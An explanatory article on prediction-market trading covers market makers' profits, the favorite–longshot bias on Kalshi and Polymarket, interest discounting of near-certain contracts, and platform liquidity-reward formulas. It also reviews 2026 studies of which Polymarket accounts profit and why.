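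A market maker's win rate can also depend on which orders takers accept. Suppose takers pay 35 cents for long shots worth 30. Ben, who has no view on the outcome, ends up holding the favorite at 65 cents, wins 70% of the time and makes an average of 5 cents a contract. If takers instead pay 60 cents for a favorite worth 55, he holds the other side at 40 cents, wins only 45% of the time and still makes an average of 5 cents. His win rate differs by 25 points between the two cases, although his strategy is the same. A maker can also raise his win rate by watching Binance and canceling stale quotes before takers accept them, since those trades are the most likely to lose.

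Zang and colleagues also interpret the result as makers keeping their quotes out of reach of informed traders and holding whichever side the remaining takers have left underpriced. In support, they cite Akey and colleagues (2026), who studied the whole Polymarket record and concluded that insider trading is unlikely to explain the biggest winners' returns. But even without inside information, a maker might profit from skill, such as a better formula for Bitcoin's chances.

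One of their own findings leaves open the possibility that forecasting could help a market maker. In markets where the price kept moving in one direction, a side priced around 29 cents won about 7% of the time. In markets where the price kept reversing, it won about 37%. A maker who could tell early which kind of market it was would have a valuable forecast. But much of that difference comes from sorting markets by what eventually happened, because the trailing side, by definition, seldom recovers in a market that trends to the end.

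The sample is also small, because the trades cover only 275 outcomes, all from about one day. If makers tend to hold the same side as each other, the margin of error on 56.8% is about 6 points either way.

Replaying the same 275 markets with a simulated maker could separate the two explanations. The simulated maker would quote a fixed distance either side of the midpoint, cancel with the same delay as the real makers, and trade against whatever orders arrived. If it earned as much per contract as the real makers did, they would not have needed to forecast Bitcoin's price. Until someone runs that comparison, the prices makers paid and the orders takers accepted explain the 56.8% better than any ability to predict the next five minutes.

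## Can a trader profit from known biases in prices?

Market makers on Kalshi gained from takers who overpaid for YES, mostly without seeking out those takers. A trader who knows in advance which prices tend to be wrong can try to make the same gains with a rule that uses only the price.

The best-known pattern is the favorite–longshot bias. Cheap contracts (long shots) pay out less often than their prices imply, and expensive ones (favorites) pay out more often. Researchers have studied it at racetracks since at least the 1940s. The two main explanations are that bettors overestimate the chance of unlikely outcomes, or that they judge the odds correctly but pay extra for a small chance of a large win.

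### Selling every long shot

The 5-cent contracts described earlier pay out only 3% of the time. If Cleo buys NO on 100 of them, on unrelated events, she spends $95 and expects to gain $2.

Each win earns her 5 cents and each loss costs 95, so one loss cancels 19 wins. With five losses she breaks even before fees, and Polymarket's fee at the 0.05 rate (24 cents on the whole batch) leaves her with a loss. Five or more losses happen about 18% of the time, even if the 3% loss rate is exactly right. If ten of the contracts lose because of the same election upset, she loses $9.50, as much as 190 wins earn.

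Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, tried nearly this rule on markets for the daily high temperature in ten cities. They chose the rule from data up to May 2026 and tested it on July. A simulated trader bought $10 of NO whenever YES on a temperature range cost 10 cents or less 30 to 48 hours before the day's peak. The trader won 97.8% of 11,924 trades but lost $153 before fees and $276 after. The average win was about 21 cents, so each $10 loss canceled about 47 wins. In the earlier data, these long shots had been overpriced by roughly a cent 48 hours before the peak, but that small edge didn't last into July.

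The same markets had a much larger error among favorites, which were overpriced rather than underpriced as the textbook bias predicts. Six hours before the peak, contracts priced from 75 to 95 cents paid out about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Buying NO against these favorites in the last 12 hours returned 51% after fees in July, but over only 184 trades, with a 95% interval from 2% to 103%. Qiu and Qiu used average trade prices and ignored the spread, so a real trader might have earned much less.

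### Returns on Kalshi

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. They used the last price before each market closed and the prices at 24-hour intervals before that, for up to ten days. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees. Buyers of contracts above 70 cents made a small but statistically significant gain after fees.

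The two sides of the trade have such different returns because they put up different amounts. A pricing error of 2 cents is 40% of a 5-cent price but only about 2% of a 95-cent price, so people who sell long shots earn a much smaller percentage than the buyers lose.

Averaged over all prices, takers lost 31.5% and makers lost 9.6%. Even makers lost money on the cheapest contracts, but those who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%. Kalshi didn't charge makers fees at the time. The maker fee it later introduced in some markets takes at most 0.9% of the stake at those prices, so makers would keep most of the gain. But the returns had a standard deviation of 33%, so a trader would need about 640 independent contracts before an average gain of 2.6% was two standard errors above zero.

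Bürgi and colleagues suggest that this risk is one reason other traders haven't competed the bias away. Another is that the markets are small. Even the busiest tenth averaged only about $526,000 in total volume, and far less is available to trade at any moment. Traders may also not have known about the bias, in which case publishing evidence of it could shrink it.

### Returns on Polymarket

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026), the largest study of the bias, uses 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. It calculates what each purchase would have returned before fees if the buyer had held it to resolution. The result depends on how the purchases are averaged.

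| What counts equally | Bought under 10 cents | Bought at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every market | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Every dollar | −19.4% | +0.83% |
| Every event | +4.1% | +0.39% |

An election with 20 candidates is one event with 20 markets. Long shots did worst in events with many markets, which lowers the return in the first row. Spending on long shots was also concentrated in events where they did badly, which lowers the return in the second. The second row's loss is very uncertain (95% interval −47% to +8%) because a few winning long shots with a lot of money on them can change the total.

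Cleo's purchases of NO at 95 cents belong in the right-hand column, where every figure is positive and small. Buyers of long shots paid an average of 1.17 cents per contract and lost 0.23 cents of that. Anyone taking the other side had to put up almost 99 cents to make 0.23 cents.

The pattern held for politics and crypto under both main ways of averaging returns, by market and by dollar. In sports, buying long shots made money under both, so a trader who sold every sports long shot would have lost money, although neither gain was statistically clear. Weather long shots lost 25% when averaged by market but gained 25% when averaged by dollar.

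Posting a bid instead of accepting an offer also made a difference:

| How the buyer traded | Price | Return, every market equal | Return, every dollar equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted a bid | Under 10 cents | −3.5% | −17.6% |
| Accepted an offer | Under 10 cents | −31.2% | −22.2% |
| Posted a bid | 90 cents or more | +0.64% | +0.82% |
| Accepted an offer | 90 cents or more | −0.46% | +0.88% |

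Favorites cost about 98 cents on average, and at the 0.05 rate a taker's fee at that price is about 0.1% of the stake. Takers would keep most of their 0.88% return after the fee when results are weighted by dollar, but they lost money even before the fee when every market counts equally. A fixed rule would spread money evenly over thousands of small markets, so a trader following one has to post bids to make a profit and wait for someone to accept them.

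The money lost on long shots comes from many traders, not just a small group of gamblers. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the 10% of accounts with the strongest habit of buying long shots. These accounts bought 27% of the next month's long shots and lost 22% on them, while everyone else lost about 20%. Long-shot buyers lost money at every level of trading experience.

### Where the two studies disagree

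Long shots lost over 60% on Kalshi. On Polymarket they lost between 6% and 19%, or gained if every event counts equally. Fees explain little of the difference, because Kalshi's taker fee is at most 7% of a cheap contract's price. Sports explain some of it, because they make up about half of Polymarket's markets and Kalshi began listing them only in early 2025. But Polymarket's crypto and politics long shots also lost only about 15% when every market counts equally. The Kalshi study also excluded hourly markets and used at most one price a day, so the two samples contain different trades.

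The results also differ for busy markets. On Polymarket, long shots lost 29% in the quarter of the data with the most previous trading and 4% to 7% in the rest. On Kalshi, the bias was about the same at every volume, though slightly stronger in the smallest markets. Neither result supports the idea that heavy trading removes the bias.

The largest pricing errors on Polymarket were in the middle of the price range. Contracts bought at around 35 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at around 60 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. By these figures, buying every contract priced at around 60 cents would have returned about 12%. But the figures count every market equally, including barely traded ones, and returns on Kalshi contracts priced above 50 cents were much smaller, so a trader should test the strategy on new data before relying on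 it.

### Overpaying for YES

The favorite–longshot bias applies equally to a 5-cent YES and a 5-cent NO. Overbuying YES is a separate habit, which Bartlett and O'Hara found among takers in markets that mostly resolve NO. The two are easy to confuse because almost every YES in a long list of candidates is a long shot.

Bürgi and colleagues' regressions help separate the favorite–longshot bias from the overpricing of YES contracts. For each type of market, they fitted a straight line relating the average profit on a YES contract to its price. Across all markets, the line crosses zero at about 51 cents, so cheap YES contracts lose money on average and expensive ones gain, as the favorite–longshot bias predicts. In events where only one of several outcomes can win, the line stays below zero at every price, with YES overpriced by about 1.7 cents at a price of 5 cents, 0.9 cents at 50 and 0.1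 cents at 95. This may be because people find it more natural to pick a candidate they like than to bet against one.

The line Bürgi and colleagues fitted for 2025 was also flatter than the one for 2024, which they read as a sign that the favorite–longshot bias was weakening. By these lines, a 95-cent YES was underpriced by 2.8 cents in 2024 and by only 0.1 cents in 2025, but a 5-cent YES was overpriced by more than 1.5 cents in both years. The 2025 data cover only four months, so the change could easily be noise. If it is real, buying expensive YES contracts had stopped working by 2025, but buying NO against cheap YES contracts still worked.

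### Why a near-certain contract can cost 96 cents

In 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and for months NO traded at around 96 cents. Read as a probability, that price gives the Second Coming a 4% chance. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, offer a duller explanation. The buyer's money was locked up for most of a year, and a gain of 4.2% was roughly what it could have earned elsewhere. They write the price as

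$$P = E[X] \times D(\tau),$$

where E[X] is the probability that the contract pays and D(τ) is the value today of a certain dollar that arrives after a time τ.

A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere can use this to judge whether 96 cents is cheap:

| Time until payout | Value today of a certain dollar | Chance of losing at which 96 cents is fair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96.2 cents | 0.2% |
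| 180 days | 98.1 cents | 2.1% |
| 30 days | 99.7 cents | 3.7% |
| 7 days | 99.9 cents | 3.9% |

The discount is almost entirely interest when the contract has a year to go. If it has only a week to go, either the chance of losing is nearly 4%, perhaps because of an unexpected ruling, or the contract is too cheap. A trader can only tell which by estimating that chance.

The discount can also look like the favorite–longshot bias. In the Jesus market, the favorite traded at 96 cents even though it was certain to pay, and the long shot traded at 4 cents. Selling the long shot earned about as much as a savings account.

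To estimate D, Gebele and Matthes looked at markets in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven days. For each length of time until payout, they assumed that the contracts with the highest prices were ones nobody doubted. The implied return averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how close to the very highest prices they set the cutoff. Contracts at 90 cents or more were also underpriced by an extra 1.7 cents for every additional 100 days until payout. Correcting for D removed between 48% and 88% of this extra underpricing.

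That range probably overstates how much of the discount is fair compensation. Gebele and Matthes estimated D from market prices, so their estimate treats anything else that makes favorites cheap, including other people's taste for long shots, as a cost of waiting. They also left out markets whose prices later reversed sharply, which a trader can't identify in advance. Comparing market designs gives better evidence. Near-certain contracts traded closer to a dollar in Polymarket markets that let traders convert NO contracts into cash early, and on Kalshi, which pays interest. Kalshi has different users and markets, though, so interest may not be the whole reason.

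Lost interest on locked-up money can't explain much of the bias on Kalshi. The study of that market used prices from the last ten days before closing, and ten days' interest at 4% is about 0.1 cents on the dollar. Its fitted line implies that a 95-cent YES is underpriced by about 1.5 cents. A trader would have to wait more than four months for payment to lose that much interest, so the gap must be mispricing or a reward for risk. Polymarket's gains on favorites are harder to classify because Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe didn't adjust for how long buyers waited. Returns of 0.83% and 0.28% equal 76 and 25 days' interest at 4%, respectively.

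### Is a bias rule a forecast?

Cleo has a forecasting edge because her 3% is closer to the truth than the market's 5%. Correcting a known error is an ordinary part of forecasting. For example, a meteorologist whose computer model predicts rain too often will lower the model's numbers. Finding the right correction takes work, since it differs between sports and politics and, in weather markets, between two days and six hours before the peak.

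However, Cleo can't estimate an event's probability until a market has priced it. She also gives every 5-cent contract the same 3% chance of paying out, so she can't tell which of them are more likely to do so.

Suppose another trader, Dina, studies the events and finds that the 100 contracts fall into two groups. Eighty have a 1% chance of paying and 20 have an 11% chance, so the average is still 3%. Dina buys NO on the 80 and YES on the 20. Ignoring fees and the spread, she expects to make $4.40, compared with Cleo's $2. Her probabilities also improve on the market's expected Brier score by 0.0020 per contract, five times Cleo's 0.0004.

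Corrections on real data improve accuracy by similarly small amounts. Gebele and Matthes found that adjusting for lock-up improved Brier scores by 0.2% to 0.8%, depending on the time until payout. Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible curve to turn weather-market prices into better probabilities, but in July it produced no statistically significant improvement on any of three accuracy measures.

The two kinds of skill are easier to separate if the substitution test uses the corrected price instead of the raw one. If 3% replaces each trader's own probabilities, Cleo still expects a $2 profit, but Dina's expected profit falls from $4.40 to $2. The $2.40 difference comes from her knowledge of the events.

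## How do platform rewards pay traders for posting orders?

Ben's spread and Cleo's 2% both come from other traders. Platforms also pay traders directly, including some whose offers nobody ever accepts.

### Why pay for an offer that doesn't trade?

A new market has an empty order book. Takers stay away because there is nothing to accept, and makers stay away because there is nobody to trade with. Informed takers make this worse, because makers have to quote wide to cover what they lose to them. Write r for the platform's payment, averaged over the contracts the maker trades. The maker's break-even condition becomes

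$$s + r \ge \alpha\,(100 - P),$$

so if a fifth of takers know the outcome and the midpoint is 50 cents, a payment of 7 cents a contract cuts the half-spread the maker needs from 10 cents to 3. The platform presumably hopes to get its money back from taker fees once people start trading.

Polymarket says it wants makers to quote on both sides, close to the midpoint, throughout a market's life. It pays liquidity rewards for orders that meet those conditions, whether or not they trade.

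### Polymarket's formula

Each market in the program has a daily pool of money, a minimum order size, and a maximum distance from the midpoint, v. Once a minute, at a random moment, Polymarket scores every order that qualifies:

$$\text{score} = \text{size} \times \left(\frac{v - s}{v}\right)^2,$$

where s is the order's distance from the midpoint. (A multiplier can raise scores during live games.) If v is 3 cents, each share scores 0.69 at half a cent from the midpoint, 0.44 at 1 cent, 0.11 at 2 cents and nothing at 3.

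Suppose the midpoint is $0.50. Ben bids $0.49 for 100 YES and offers 100 at $0.51, scoring 100 × (2/3)² = 44.4 on each side. Emil bids $0.48 for 400 and offers 400 at $0.52, scoring 400 × (1/3)² = 44.4 on each side. If they are the only makers and both stay all day, each gets $50 from a $100 pool whether or not the event happens, because the formula doesn't include the outcome or anyone's probability estimate. Ben has committed $98 to his two orders and Emil $384.

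Polymarket then combines the two sides. If a maker scores Q₁ on one side and Q₂ on the other, the result for that minute is

$$Q = \max\!\left(\min(Q_1, Q_2),\ \frac{\max(Q_1, Q_2)}{c}\right).$$

The May 2026 version of Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* listed c as 3 on all markets. If Ben withdraws his offer and keeps only his bid, his score drops from 44.4 to 14.8, and his share of the pool drops from a half to a quarter.

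When the midpoint is below 10 cents or above 90, a maker with orders on only one side scores nothing. The rule is probably meant to stop makers from collecting rewards on the cheaper side while leaving the other side empty. At a midpoint of 5 cents, a bid for 100 YES at 4 cents risks at most $4. An offer to sell 100 YES at 6 cents amounts to a bid for 100 NO at 94 cents, which risks $94. Makers do seem to dislike that risk. In a sample of 600 Polymarket markets, Dubach found that spreads were widest relative to price on the cheapest contracts, at 13–18% of the midpoint, and attributes this to makers having little to gain and a lot to lose.

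Finally, Polymarket divides each maker's score by all makers' total score for that minute, adds up these shares over the day's 1,440 samples and pays out the pool in proportion. A minute at 4 a.m. counts as much as one at the busiest time of day, and a maker who is alone in the book gets that minute's entire share.

A 2023 explainer, *An In-Depth Overview of Polymarket's Market Making Rewards Program*, gives an example whose result still holds under the current scoring rule. The midpoint is 35 cents and v is 5 cents. One maker commits about $435 to orders for 1,100 shares, 3 to 4 cents from the midpoint, and gets 58% of the reward. The other commits $81 to orders for 150 shares, 1 cent from the midpoint, and gets 42%. The first maker also has a bid for 1,000 shares exactly 5 cents away, which ties up another $600 and scores nothing.

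### Kalshi and Gemini

Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* is open to most of its regular US customers and uses a different formula. Once a second, Kalshi counts the contracts on each side of the book, from the best bid down, until the count reaches a set target size. Only orders included in the count can score. The reference price is the price at which the count reaches a fifth of the target. Orders at that price or better score their full size, and Kalshi multiplies the size of the others by a discount factor for each tick (price step) they are behind it.

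With a target of 500 contracts, Ben's 100 set the reference price and Emil's 400, one tick behind, make up the rest. If the discount factor is 0.5, Emil scores 200 to Ben's 100 and gets two-thirds of the reward pool. If it is 1.00, which Kalshi allows, Emil's score isn't reduced for being a tick behind, and he gets 80%. They split the pool equally only if the factor is 0.25.

Gemini, a crypto exchange that also lists event contracts, scored orders once a minute on a quadratic curve like Polymarket's. Its *Liquidity Rewards Program* counted at most 250 contracts per order, so the last 150 contracts in Emil's order would have earned him no extra reward.

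| | Polymarket | Kalshi | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Every minute | Every second | Every minute |
| Furthest order that scores | Set for each market | Depends on the target size | 10 cents from the midpoint |
| One-sided quotes | A third of the score, or none near 0 and 100 cents | Full score for that side | Lose a 1.5× bonus |
| Daily pool | Set for each market | $1–$1,000 per market | Typically $10–$1,000 |
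| Status | Running in late November 2026 | Ends January 1, 2027 | Paused on November 6, 2026 |

Kalshi pays rewards only for the seconds when both sides of the order book reach the target. In its example, a maker with 20% of the score in a period with $100 in rewards gets $16 instead of $20, because the book missed the target a fifth of the time.

None of this income is secure. Gemini gives no date for restarting its program, and Kalshi reserves the right to end its program at any time. In an August 12 advisory, staff at the CFTC, a US regulator, also signaled closer scrutiny of the filings exchanges make for such programs (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026, *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*).

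### Farming the reward

Farming means quoting mainly to collect the reward while trying not to trade. Emil can do this more easily than Ben because takers reach Ben's offers first. If minor news raises the fair price from 50 to 52 cents, somebody buys Ben's 100 contracts at 51 and he loses $1, while nobody has a reason to take Emil's offer at 52.

Emil loses more than Ben on big news. If a trader learns that the event won't happen and sells YES to every bidder, Ben loses $49, about one day's reward, and Emil loses $192, nearly four days' worth. Every maker faces this adverse selection, but Emil earns almost no spread to offset it. The rewards also shrink as others join. If eight more makers quote like Ben, each of the ten gets $10 a day, and Emil needs 19 quiet days to recover the $192.

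Farmers can reduce the risk by cancelling their orders around scheduled news. Suppose the contract concerns an inflation figure due at 8:30 a.m. If Ben cancels his orders for the ten minutes around the release and Emil stays, Ben misses ten of the day's 1,440 samples and gives up about 35 cents of his $50. Gemini required makers to be present for only half of its snapshots. A platform can therefore spend its whole budget on quiet hours and still have an empty book when its customers most want to trade. Something similar happens in the five-minute Bitcoin markets. Zang and colleagues cite evidence from Dai and colleagues that makers sharply cut the size of their quotes near the end of a contract whose outcome is still close.

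Polymarket has tried to pay more for orders posted when the risk is higher. In April 2026 it budgeted over $5 million for sports and esports, and it set aside $7,200 of the $10,000 for each English Premier League match for the time after kickoff. It also tries to prevent makers from earning rewards on offers that vanish before anyone can accept them. During live games, takers' orders are held for a short delay, and a maker's order must stay in the book for at least that long to count toward rewards. This rule doesn't cover crypto and finance markets, where the delay is only a fraction of a second.

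Kalshi also has a Liquidity Provider Program for professional firms. Makers who have signed an agreement with the exchange can bid in an auction, naming the smallest reward they would accept for meeting set requirements in a group of markets. Kalshi does not publish the bids, which would be strong evidence of what it costs to keep a market open.

Other abuses involve settlement rather than quoting. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026) traced $13,397.65 in liquidity rewards to 1,567 addresses that had abused the settlement process.

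### Payment for trades instead of offers

Farming doesn't work when the platform pays only for completed trades. In early 2026, Polymarket US's *Incentive Programs* described a scheme that divided a weekly pool among participants according to how much money had changed hands on their standing orders. Two accounts could trade back and forth to run up the total, so Polymarket US capped what participants could collect.

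Maker rebates also depend on trades. Polymarket began them in January 2026 on its 15-minute crypto contracts. According to Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program*, makers shared all of the taker fees for the first three days and 20% after that. By autumn, Polymarket was returning 15% to 25% of the fees in most kinds of market, and any maker whose share came to at least $1 could claim it. On November 20, Polymarket replaced these shared pools with volume tiers, under which makers who trade too little normally get nothing.

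The rebates are small, at 0.19 cents per contract for a fourth-tier maker on a 50-cent sports contract. In Ben's example, where the half-spread is 1 cent and informed takers know the outcome, this rebate raises the share of informed takers at which he breaks even from 2% to about 2.4%. Rebates fell the most in markets where Polymarket also cut the taker fee rate to 0.01, which include weather and most crypto. On a 50-cent Ether contract, a fourth-tier maker now gets about 0.04 cents, compared with an average of 0.35 cents from the old pool.

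As of June 2026, Gemini's *Maker Rebate Program* gave makers 30% of the taker fee on contracts priced from 20 to 80 cents. Gemini also charges makers a fee, so on 100 contracts at 50 cents, the maker received 52 cents, paid 44 cents and kept 8 cents.

### Interest on money that is waiting

Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to customers in the United States who keep an average balance of at least $250. This interest lets a slow arbitrage trade run longer and still beat a savings account. The trader who bought 100 three-candidate sets would otherwise stay ahead of a 4% savings account for only 51 days. The interest cuts the return that trader gives up to half a percentage point a year, so the trade stays ahead for a little over 13 months.

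As of March 2026, Polymarket paid a 4% annual reward on some long-dated positions from its own treasury. The eligible markets included the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027. Polymarket checked each trader's holdings once an hour, valued them at the midpoint and counted YES and NO alike. A trader could therefore split $10,000 into 10,000 YES and 10,000 NO shares on one question, hold both and collect about $400 a year with no exposure to the result and no need to forecast it. That return was only what a savings account would pay, and the trader had to trust the platform with the money.

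### How much do rewards add to spreads?

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of makers' income into spreads, rewards and rebates. The main studies of makers' profits measure only trading. Zang and colleagues, for instance, split makers' profit between settlement and earlier trading, and so leave out rewards. A maker with a small trading loss in these studies might still have made money overall.

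In August 2026, Polymarket set aside up to $550,000, or about $17,700 a day, for makers in five-minute crypto markets while it moved those contracts to average-price settlement. The daily amount would have added about 40% to the $45,300 that Zang and colleagues' consistent makers gained from a day's trading in Bitcoin contracts, but the pool also covered other coins, and $550,000 was a maximum.

Rebates on crypto may have been worth more. Dune counted $24 million in the first three months of fees. If makers got 20% of that, the rate in both mid-January and the autumn, they received about $4.8 million, or $1.6 million a month.

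A sports reward is worth less per contract when people trade more. The $10,000 for a Premier League match adds 1 cent per contract if makers trade a million contracts, and a tenth of a cent if they trade ten million. Makers in Kalshi's broad-based markets earned 0.82 cents per contract from trading, so a reward could double a maker's income in a quiet match but add little in a popular one. In April, Polymarket offered $24,000 for each Champions League quarter-final and $100 for a match in the Czech First League. A small maker may do better in the Czech match if nobody else quotes there.

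Researchers could replace these estimates with actual figures for Polymarket, which sends rewards and rebates to makers' blockchain addresses. They could add each address's payments to its trading profit and see how many makers would have lost money without them.

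## How much of traders' profit comes from forecasting?

The blockchain records both accounts in every Polymarket trade, so researchers can work out which accounts made money without knowing who owns them. Several teams did this in 2026, and they agree that most accounts lost money and a small number took most of the gains. They disagree about whether the winners were good forecasters, in large part because they define forecasting differently.

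### Right half the time, and $133 million ahead

Joshua Della Vedova, of the University of San Diego, studied 222 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to February 2026. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, which quotes his paper, retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money. Automated accounts, the only group to profit, picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million.

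Della Vedova sorted accounts by how they traded, and LeCompte (2026), in *Prediction Versus Execution*, gives the rules. A "bot" is any account with more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in all, so a person who placed 1,001 bets by hand over three years counts as one. This group has 73,935 accounts. Another 1.3 million accounts made 10 to 1,000 trades and count as active retail. The rest are casual accounts, accounts that traded once, and about 65,000 "sophisticated" accounts with over $10,000 of volume.

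Each trade's result can be split into direction (whether the trader held the winning side) and execution (how good the price was). Suppose Ana and Cleo each buy one YES contract on an event that happens. Ana paid $0.50 and gains $0.50, while Cleo paid $0.85 and gains $0.15. Both held the winning side, but Ana made more than three times as much because she bought at a better price.

The losing trades matter too. If an account buys contracts in equal numbers, holds them to resolution and pays no fees, its average profit per contract is

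$$w - q,$$

where w is the share of its contracts that win and q is the average price it paid. If Ana wins 55% of the time at $0.50, she makes 5 cents a contract. If Cleo wins 80% of the time at $0.85, she loses 5 cents. So retail traders can win 51.3% of the time and lose money by paying more than 51.3 cents on average, and bots can win 49.9% of the time and profit by paying less than 49.9.

Della Vedova finds that among human traders, direction (how often they pick the winner) and execution (how good their prices are) are almost unrelated, sharing less than 1% of their variance. He attributes the retail losses to timing. Accurate traders tend to buy after the price has moved, and they lose more from the worse price than they gain from their accuracy.

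But as with the makers in Bitcoin contracts, we can't tell much about forecasting from a win rate without knowing the prices paid. The trader who bought YES on all three candidates for a total of 95 cents wins only one contract in three but is certain to profit. A market maker who ends up buying YES and NO equally often wins about half. Many bots are arbitrageurs or market makers, so we would expect bots' win rate to be near 50% whether or not they can forecast.

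Stronger evidence is that no group's win rate beat the benchmark implied by market prices. This is hard to reconcile with the $133 million, though. By the formula above, accounts that hold to resolution can profit only if they win more often than the prices they paid implied. The bots must have paid less than the benchmark price, done better on their larger trades, or sold before resolution, and each of these could involve some forecasting.

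### Buying eight days before the end

On average, bots entered their positions more than eight days before resolution and casual traders about three days before. Quantpedia reports that roughly 70% of the bots' advantage came from this timing and the rest from earning the spread and better order placement. Della Vedova counts the entire advantage as execution.

Entering early doesn't earn anything by itself, however. Suppose a contract costs $0.50 eight days before the end, and three days before the end it will cost either $0.85 or $0.15, with equal probability. If those prices are fair, a trader who buys at $0.50 wins half the time and breaks even. A trader who waits and buys at $0.85 wins 85% of the time and also breaks even. Ana looks cleverer than Cleo in the first example only because we picked a contract that won.

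If bots did earn more by being early, they either bought below the fair price at the time or bought contracts whose prices later rose more often than they fell. They could have bought below the fair price without forecasting. New markets have few offers and wide spreads, so a maker who arrives early should earn more per contract, and some early prices may have a known bias. Compensation for tying up money can't explain much over eight days. But an account that repeatedly picks contracts that later rise has a forecasting edge.

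The substitution test would separate these cases by valuing each purchase at the midpoint when it happened. The profit that remains came from buying at a good price, and the rest came from later price changes. An execution measure that compares the entry price with the final payout mixes the two. So the 30% of profit from spreads and order placement needs no forecast, while the 70% from timing could come from forecasting, early market making, or both.

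The comparison in days may also partly reflect the groups trading in different markets. Eight days before the end is late in a presidential race, but a five-minute Bitcoin contract can't be bought that early. If casual traders mostly bet on this weekend's games, they will appear to enter late even if they bought as soon as the market opened.

Della Vedova applied the same split to 14.1 million option contracts from Cboe, a US options exchange. Direction and execution were again nearly separate, but the more accurate traders did earn more. He attributes this difference to options traders choosing a strike price and an expiry date as well as a direction. This suggests that the gap between accuracy and profit on Polymarket is partly due to how event contracts work.

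### Who holds the gains

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) covers 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted limit orders (offers at a set price that wait for a taker), while unsuccessful ones mostly accepted other people's offers.

These figures changed between versions of the paper. LeCompte (2026), in *Epitome of Trading Expertise?*, describes a March version with about 70 million trades by 1.4 million users, ending in October 2025. Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, reports from an earlier draft that the top 1% of traders took 84% of the gains and that 70.8% of users had lost money. The abstract for a June seminar, on HEC Paris' *Who Wins and Who Loses In Prediction Markets?* (2026), attributes the 76.5% to the top 1% of all users, while the working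 paper from the same month attributes it to the top 1% of users with a profit. With about 2.4 million users, of whom roughly 31% made money, the first group has about 24,000 accounts and the second about 7,400.

According to figures that three of the four authors gave *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026) in August, about 40% of users had made money, and the top 0.1% had taken roughly half of all gains.

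Other counts cover different groups of traders. A Wall Street Journal analysis of 1.6 million accounts found that fewer than 2,000 made nearly $500 million, according to SportsGameOdds' *Prediction Markets Beat Professional Forecasters*. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027), a paper for a conference next year, examines trading in 2026 up to October 17.

| Analysis | Group | Share of all gains |
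|---|---|---|
| Akey and colleagues, earlier draft | Top 1% of traders | 84% |
| Akey and colleagues, June 2026 | Top 1% of profitable users | 76.5% |
| Three of the same authors, August 2026 | Top 0.1% of traders | About 50% |
| Wall Street Journal | Top 0.1% of accounts | 67% |
| Jia and Sun | Top 1% of wallets in 2026 | 89.2% |

Whichever row is right, a few thousand accounts hold most of the winnings. Luck alone could produce this concentration because people bet very different amounts. If everyone made many even bets of the same size, the luckiest 1% of winners would hold less than 4% of the gains. Finance Magnates' *Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less Than Trading the Odds* reports that the top 1% of Polymarket accounts supplied 72.8% of the $181.93 million deposited on one tournament for the video game Dota 2. If that is at all typical, large accounts would take most of the gains, and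 most of the losses, even without skill.

The Edge Singapore reports that almost half of the two million wallets active since early 2025 had made or lost less than $10. Most of these wallets lost money, but their owners were trying the site out, so the fact that most traders lose is also less informative than it looks.

The limit-order finding fits the Kalshi evidence that makers do better than takers, and it helps explain why traders who predict correctly often don't profit. Zhuanfeng's *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), a reader's summary of Akey and colleagues' paper, reports that about one in five losing traders got the direction right but lost money because they traded at bad prices. But posting orders isn't enough to make a profit. Akey and colleagues told Investments & Wealth Review that the biggest losers also provide liquidity.

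Some market makers do better than others, and forecasting may be part of the reason. In a Hacker News discussion of the paper, a commenter who writes as one of the study's authors says that a good prediction model and fast data also help traders who post orders. A developer of trading tools in the same thread thinks instead that much of what looks like skilled market making on Polymarket is arbitrage against other platforms, where the same question can trade 3–8% apart for hours. Polymarket's records can't show which explanation is right, because they include only one half of such a trade. An account that buys YES on Polymarket at $0.62 and NO on Kalshi at $0.34 looks, in Polymarket's records, like it is betting on the event.

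Kalshi's public data don't identify accounts, but *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses anonymized account records that the exchange provided from its 2024 election trading. Traders with more than 5,000 trades made up 79% of the volume and had the highest returns, while people who traded once had the lowest. This ranking mostly reflects Trump's win, since the active traders put 64% of their volume in the main contract on Trump and the one-time traders put 73% on Harris. Among people with over 100 trades, four-fifths of the volume came from accounts that held both sides of a contract at different times, and the prices those accounts paid were fair on average. Traders who pay fair prices make nothing on average from the outcome, so any profit these accounts made probably came from buying and reselling.

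### Separating luck from skill

*Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?*, by four researchers at London Business School and Yale, examines whether accurate prices come from the whole crowd or from a few people who know more. It covers 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of Polymarket trading from 2023 to 2025. The researchers compared each account's results with what it would have earned by choosing sides at random, and classed the account as skilled if its gains were too large to put down to chance (LeCompte 2026, *Wisdom of a Few?*).

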